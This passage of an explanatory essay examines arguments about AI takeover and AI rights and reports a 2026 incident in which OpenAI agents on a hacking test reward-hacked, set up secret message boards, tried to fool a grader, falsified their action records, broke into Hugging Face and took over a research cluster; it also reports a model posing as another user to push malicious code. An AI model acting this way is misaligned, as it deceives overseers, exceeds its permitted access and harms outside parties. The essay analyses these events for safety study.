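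Assadi has a better reply to the hen comparison. People cannot negotiate with hens, but AIs can talk to humans, and parties of very unequal sophistication often trade. Amazon, for example, does not threaten a man selling ice cream on a beach. Assadi adds that conquerors have seldom taken everything, and that some Indian royal houses older than British rule kept their lands until 1948. The worst case he found is Tasmania, where a far more powerful society suddenly met an isolated one and there was no authority to bargain with. He infers that humans are safest if many kinds of AI develop slowly inside mixed organisations. A single AI that outpaced everyone else would not need anyone's trust, and he puts the chance of the very fast software progress that might produce one at 5–10%.

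### Property for AIs

The ice cream seller and Amazon can both own things and go to court. AIs can do neither. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a 2026 article in the *Virginia Law Review*, argue that this makes conflict likely. A company that finds its AI pursuing the wrong goals will want to switch it off or retrain it, and courts and police will take the company's side. The AI can foresee this and has reason to strike first. They model the situation as a game, with the AIs' payoff given first in each cell:

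| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Attacking an AI includes shutting it down or retraining it. If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking too and nothing otherwise. If humans hold back, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 otherwise. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Both end up with 1,000, although each would get 3,000 if neither attacked.

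A legal right not to be deleted would not reliably solve this. Under such a right, humans give up something so that AIs do better by obeying than by rebelling. AIs need more than 1,000 to prefer obeying. Humans would otherwise get 5,000 and can give up at most 2,000 before they do better by leaving the AIs alone, so a deal is possible. But if the prize for a one-sided attack were 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have less than 999 to give up, and no deal would work. AIs would also suspect that humans might withdraw the right later.

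Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for harm. A contract not to go to war would be useless, because the courts might not survive to enforce it. But courts can enforce ordinary, smaller deals, such as an AI inventing a vaccine in return for computing time. Suppose each deal is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 deals, each side has gained more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking, and the deals can continue. Peace is then the best outcome for both, although a side that expects an attack should still attack first. The rights also help to reduce that expectation, by signalling that humans intend to trade.

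This works only if both sides expect the trade to last. If AIs expected 1,000 more deals and then nothing worth buying from humans, peace would be worth 3,000 to them and attack would be worth 5,000. Salib and Goldstein think human work could stay valuable for a long time, even to AIs that are better at everything. An AI short of chips might pay people to maintain its servers, to free its chips for more important work. But if it were short of energy, which people also need to live, it would do better to take the energy and let them die. Erdil expects human wages to fall in the end. If they fall because AIs no longer need human labour, trade will no longer give AIs a reason to keep the peace, and humans will be left with Assadi's argument, which does not require them to have anything to sell.

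Both proposals expose a gap in the case Erdil and Besiroglu made to Patel. Erdil relied on AIs having something to lose by undermining existing rules, but those rules give AIs no income or property of their own. Legally, the human share would stay at 100% however much of the work AIs did. Legislators would have to change the law to give AIs a stake in it, and that change would also allow the human share to shrink.

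Salib and Goldstein oppose giving AIs rights to self-improvement, privacy and unsupervised copying, because an AI that could multiply or strengthen itself quickly would upset the balance that gives both sides a reason to keep the peace. Erdil's forecast of 30% growth depends on companies being able to copy AI workers as they build machines. If every copy could own property, lawmakers might have to limit the copying, which would also limit the growth that is supposed to make a 1% share enough to live on.

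## November 2025 to December 2026: what AI behaviour has shown about misalignment and collusion

Erdil told Patel that AIs' own preferences were probably the biggest reason to doubt a takeover. Seven months later, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) developed this argument in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect present training methods to give AIs alien preferences. They think such AIs, once strong enough, would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. They cited six kinds of misbehaviour as signs of "alien drives", including blackmail, cheating on coding tasks and antisemitic outbursts by the chatbot Grok. Barnett and colleagues answered that all six are rare and distinctly human. Millions of people use AIs every day, often in situations that never came up in training, and hardly ever catch one plotting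 to kill everyone.

Yudkowsky and Soares think friendly behaviour is weak evidence because companies train chatbots to act friendly. Barnett and colleagues compared this view to suspecting that a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office plans to poison everyone. That is possible, they argued, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence. The comparison is imperfect because the colleague has not been trained to seem generous.

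Human faults can also be dangerous. Patel had pointed out in April that Cortés was human. Barnett and colleagues argued that anyone who would accept superintelligent humans should accept morally similar superintelligent AIs. But few people would want a superintelligent human who resorted to blackmail, even rarely, and a company can run thousands of copies of an AI with the same fault.

The essay's second argument is about training, which Yudkowsky and Soares compare to evolution. Evolution produced tastes that nobody could have predicted, such as the human liking for ice cream. Barnett and colleagues object that evolution can only change genes, which contain nothing of what an animal learns in its lifetime, while training adjusts every connection in an AI's network. They think training is more like bringing up a child, who will almost certainly condemn lending money at interest if raised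 where everyone condemns it. This is a good reason to expect training to have strong effects, but those effects depend on what developers actually reward, which may differ from what they meant to.

Yudkowsky and Soares also say that developers will have only one try, because they can test their methods only on AIs too weak to take over, and the methods must then work on the first AI that could. Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect a sharp line between the two kinds of AI. They note that nobody could easily shut down Microsoft, but Microsoft could not conquer the world either. They expect AIs to pass through a similar middle range, in which developers can find and correct faults, as they did between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

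This works for faults that appear early, but it would not work for an AI that behaved well only because a takeover would fail. Such an AI would pass every test until it was strong enough to succeed. Barnett and colleagues thought the most plausible risks were those visible in existing systems, and gave reward hacking as an example. Eight months later, reward hacking led to the most serious known case of AIs working together against their operators' wishes.

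### The OpenAI incident

Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart set up secret message boards. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and later took control of part of OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) covers all of these events. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines the week of 7 to 13 July for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, a safety organisation. Press reports such as *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months leading up to Hugging Face hack* (Forlini, 2026) concern the same incident, as does Patel's August article for the Dwarkesh Podcast, although Patel divides the story into three successive AI "civilizations".

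The trouble began in training on 12 May, when an agent that lacked a file it needed left a note asking other agents for it. OpenAI later found that unauthorised messages and attempts to probe the surrounding systems had both become more common during one training run, and that training had reinforced the probing. The company had also trained its models to work in teams, and believes this led to the secret messages. A team of OpenAI staff noticed some of the messages in late May. When message traffic crashed a shared service on 4 July, the staff who repaired it did not know what the agents had been using it for. The repair erased the messages, and testing resumed.

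On 7 July OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. The test's makers estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible. On 8 July an agent stuck on one of these tasks started a new message board. About 1,200 agents joined it and sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 95% of the attackers were copies of one unreleased model. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public.

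The agents were trying to pass the test, and within hours they found a way to produce the right answers without doing the hacking that the tasks required. But they had read about the test online and believed that a grader would check their methods, so they spent days looking for ways to fool it. OpenAI's grader did not check their methods and would have passed them. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the grader. In a sample of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 gave this as one of their reasons.

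When the agents tried to hide something, it was mostly from the grader, and they rarely thought about deceiving people. At least a fifth showed an interest in falsifying the records of their own actions, and about 7% did so in small trials. Many wrote that the attack was unethical or outside their task, but at most six considered telling a human, and none told one. Some refused to take part, and OpenAI found agents that tried to stop others from transferring private data.

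Most of the agents stopped suddenly on 12 July, and the investigators could not establish why. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. But agents running on a newer model found the old messages and continued the work. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes one that used material left by earlier agents to give itself administrator access. By 19 July agents controlled a research cluster at OpenAI. Their activity set off an alarm, and the company began shutting down the tests. Patel complained that no outsider had investigated this last stage.

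Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI to examine far more text than three people could read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it. Copies of Sol had taken part in the attack, and the investigators said they could not rule out that Sol had misled them.

The incident supports Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu on one point, since training did shape what the models did. It rewarded cheating and produced models that cheated, but it did not directly reward the whole plan. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Ajeya Cotra*, Cotra, one of the three investigators, argues that the agents never attacked Hugging Face in training, so they must have combined habits from training with plans of their own.

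Their claim that misbehaviour is rare needs a qualification, because misbehaviour can be rare overall but nearly universal in some situations. Most agents in the test never found the board, but more than 90% of those active on it during the attack joined in.

The July attempt to fix the fault failed within days because it removed the messages but left the models' habits as they were. OpenAI later went further by halting some training, extending its monitoring and rewarding models for stopping when a task is impossible. It also found that the rate at which models broke into infrastructure during this test could fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. These agents were in the middle range that the essay described, because they could resist control for a while but people stopped them and learned from what they had done.

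### What the agents' cooperation shows

Patel had doubted that an AI would start a conspiracy over a test score, that other AIs would join, and that nobody would inform on them. He told Cotra he had been wrong about much of this. He thought he had underrated how similar copies are when they share a model and a prompt: "it's like one guy, really".

This is good evidence for his April 2025 argument that copies would find it easy to work together, but weaker evidence that they would do so in an economy. OpenAI had trained these models to cooperate, and nobody has repeated the test with copies that lacked this training. One agent's success also did not harm the others, whereas copies working for rival firms would often have opposed interests.

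Still, several agents risked or ruined their own chances in experiments that could help only the others. Many of them believed they had already failed, because they had seen an answer obtained by cheating and expected the grader to notice. One agent that still had a large budget hesitated, then agreed under pressure from the others, writing that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero".

Another agent had proposed its own experiment of this kind, then backed out. It was more than 90% confident in the answer it already had, and thought the experiment had a more than 10% chance of spoiling its run. This is a small piece of evidence on whether AIs are averse to risk, a question Erdil had left open. Agents with something to lose were sometimes more careful, as his argument requires. But these agents had no income or property and risked only a test score, so the incident does not test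 whether trade and law would have restrained them.

The agents developed rules of their own, which bears on whether AIs could break rules with humans while keeping them with one another. Some agents became the recognised owners of shared resources and decided who could use them, and others could veto a risky plan. Cotra said that agents mostly obeyed. One of these resources was a computer they had taken over from another company's customer, and they respected one another's claims to it while ignoring the customer's. Critics of Erdil had predicted this pattern, and it suggests that the cost to AIs of robbing only humans, called *c* earlier, could be low. However, the order lasted only days, and some agents ignored requests to pause and got in each other's way.

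### Whether AIs of different makers would unite

All the known participants came from OpenAI. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ryan Greenblatt*, recorded while Greenblatt was working on the investigation, Patel accepted that an AI trained as part of a company might serve that company, but he saw no reason for it to join a "global communist uprising" of AIs from every company.

Greenblatt gave several reasons why AIs might collude. Companies train new models partly on data from older ones, which can pass on traits that are hard to remove. He said that Google had found its models prone to despair, and that the trait survived after staff removed every visible example of it from the training data. AI-run firms might also trade stores of knowledge that humans cannot read, which would give their AIs a private channel. And a takeover might not need a wide alliance, because a small group of AIs in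 charge of training the next model could give it their own goals.

The 2026 incident is evidence for only some of these possibilities. Agents passed on methods from one OpenAI model to a later one. Nothing like this happened between rival companies' models, and Greenblatt's last route would make an alliance between them unnecessary.

Patel suggested to Cotra that independently developed models, including open ones that anyone can run, could act as a check because they would be more likely to report a conspiracy. Cotra doubted that open models could check the leading ones, because they would be so much less capable. This is also a problem for Erdil's defence, in which AIs would side with humans against other AIs. They could not help much if they were far weaker than the AIs they opposed.

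Greenblatt also described a case from the UK AI Security Institute's tests of Mythos, an Anthropic model. By his account, the model submitted a change containing malicious code to a public software project. When the person in charge refused it, the model opened a second account and posed as another user who wanted the change. The model deceived a human without help from any other AI.

### Whether the agents sought power

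The OpenAI agents gathered passwords, internet access and control of other computers, often because these might be useful to the group later. This fits the old argument that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources. But their goal was to pass a test, and they showed no interest in ruling anyone. Cotra said that they barely thought about humans. She did not find this very reassuring, because the same models understand people well when they work as chatbots. The agents planned around the grader because they had read about one, and she thought they might have planned just as carefully around human inspectors if they had read about those.

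A less famous episode suggests she may be right. According to the software developer Simon Willison, agents he believed were OpenAI's made about 13,000 edits to a disused German wiki in a week in June 2026. When they noticed a human moderator was deleting their pages, they made backup copies and warned one another.

Cotra wrote, in a passage quoted in Patel's Dwarkesh Podcast article, that compared with the cheating known six months earlier, this seemed to her over halfway to a complete takeover by AIs. This is a judgement, and there is no agreed scale for measuring it. The agents cooperated well and were willing to break the law for days to reach a trivial goal. But they did not try to stay hidden for long, keep themselves running after the test or control what people did, and a takeover would probably require all three. Greenblatt put the chance of an AI takeover by 2040 at about 35 or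 40%. Patel ended their conversation, which took place before the full reports came out, still unconvinced that takeover was very likely.

### Better test scores, and models that suspect a test

Other evidence favours Erdil and Besiroglu. Anthropic audits each generation of its models with scenarios in which a model could misbehave, for instance by copying itself out of the company's systems or cheating on a coding task. Patel told Greenblatt that models had become less likely to misbehave in such scenarios, though not with every new version, even as developers greatly increased the kind of training that can reward cheating. The November 2025 essay predicted this sort of correction.

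Greenblatt guessed that the models recognised most of these scenarios as tests. If so, test scores alone cannot show whether the models would also behave well outside tests. He thought tasks at the limit of a model's abilities would be more revealing, because he had seen the worst cheating on such tasks.

Patel asked what evidence could ever count against the prediction of doom if better scores could mean that things were getting worse. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu had made the same complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares. Greenblatt answered that better scores were good news, though less good than they seemed, and that worse scores would have worried him more. In 2025 he had expected misbehaviour to become rarer and the worst cases to become more serious. He said this had roughly happened, except that some kinds of misbehaviour had recently become more common again.

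Low rates of misbehaviour also protect people less when agents can share what they find. If 10,000 agents each have an independent one in 10,000 chance of starting a secret message board, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)<sup>10,000</sup>, or about 63%. The other agents could then use that board if they found it, without having to start their own.

### The slow transition

Erdil and Besiroglu's case also depends on AI advancing gradually, with no laboratory getting far ahead. Greenblatt expected much faster progress. His median forecast was that AI research would be fully automated around 2030 or 2031, and that AI would beat humans at every job around 2033. He thought that once AIs matched the best human researchers, four or five years' worth of progress might take only one year.

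Patel's main doubt, like Besiroglu's, was that new ideas have to wait for chips. He said many researchers were trying to make models reason in 2022 but succeeded only once they had far more computing power. Greenblatt agreed that computing power helps a great deal, partly because it makes up for mistakes in setting up experiments. But he thought the same methods could probably have given interesting results in mathematics even on GPT-3, a model from 2020, if researchers had got the details right. A large supply of skilled AI labour would help with such details. By the end Patel found a large acceleration plausible, but he was unsure about one as large as the one they had discussed.

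Greenblatt's dates are one researcher's forecast, and chip shortages could still slow progress as Besiroglu expected. The dates fall a few years after 2027, the date at which Besiroglu had conceded that a software-only singularity would be quite likely. But they are more than a decade earlier than Erdil's date of about 2045 and leave much less time for the gradual correction of faults that the November 2025 essay relied on.

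The number of independent AI developers matters as well as the speed. Erdil and Besiroglu expected many firms and countries to have comparable systems. Patel told Cotra that from 2028 most of the world's computing power would belong to OpenAI and Anthropic. If he is right, most of the AIs working in the economy could be copies of two companies' models.
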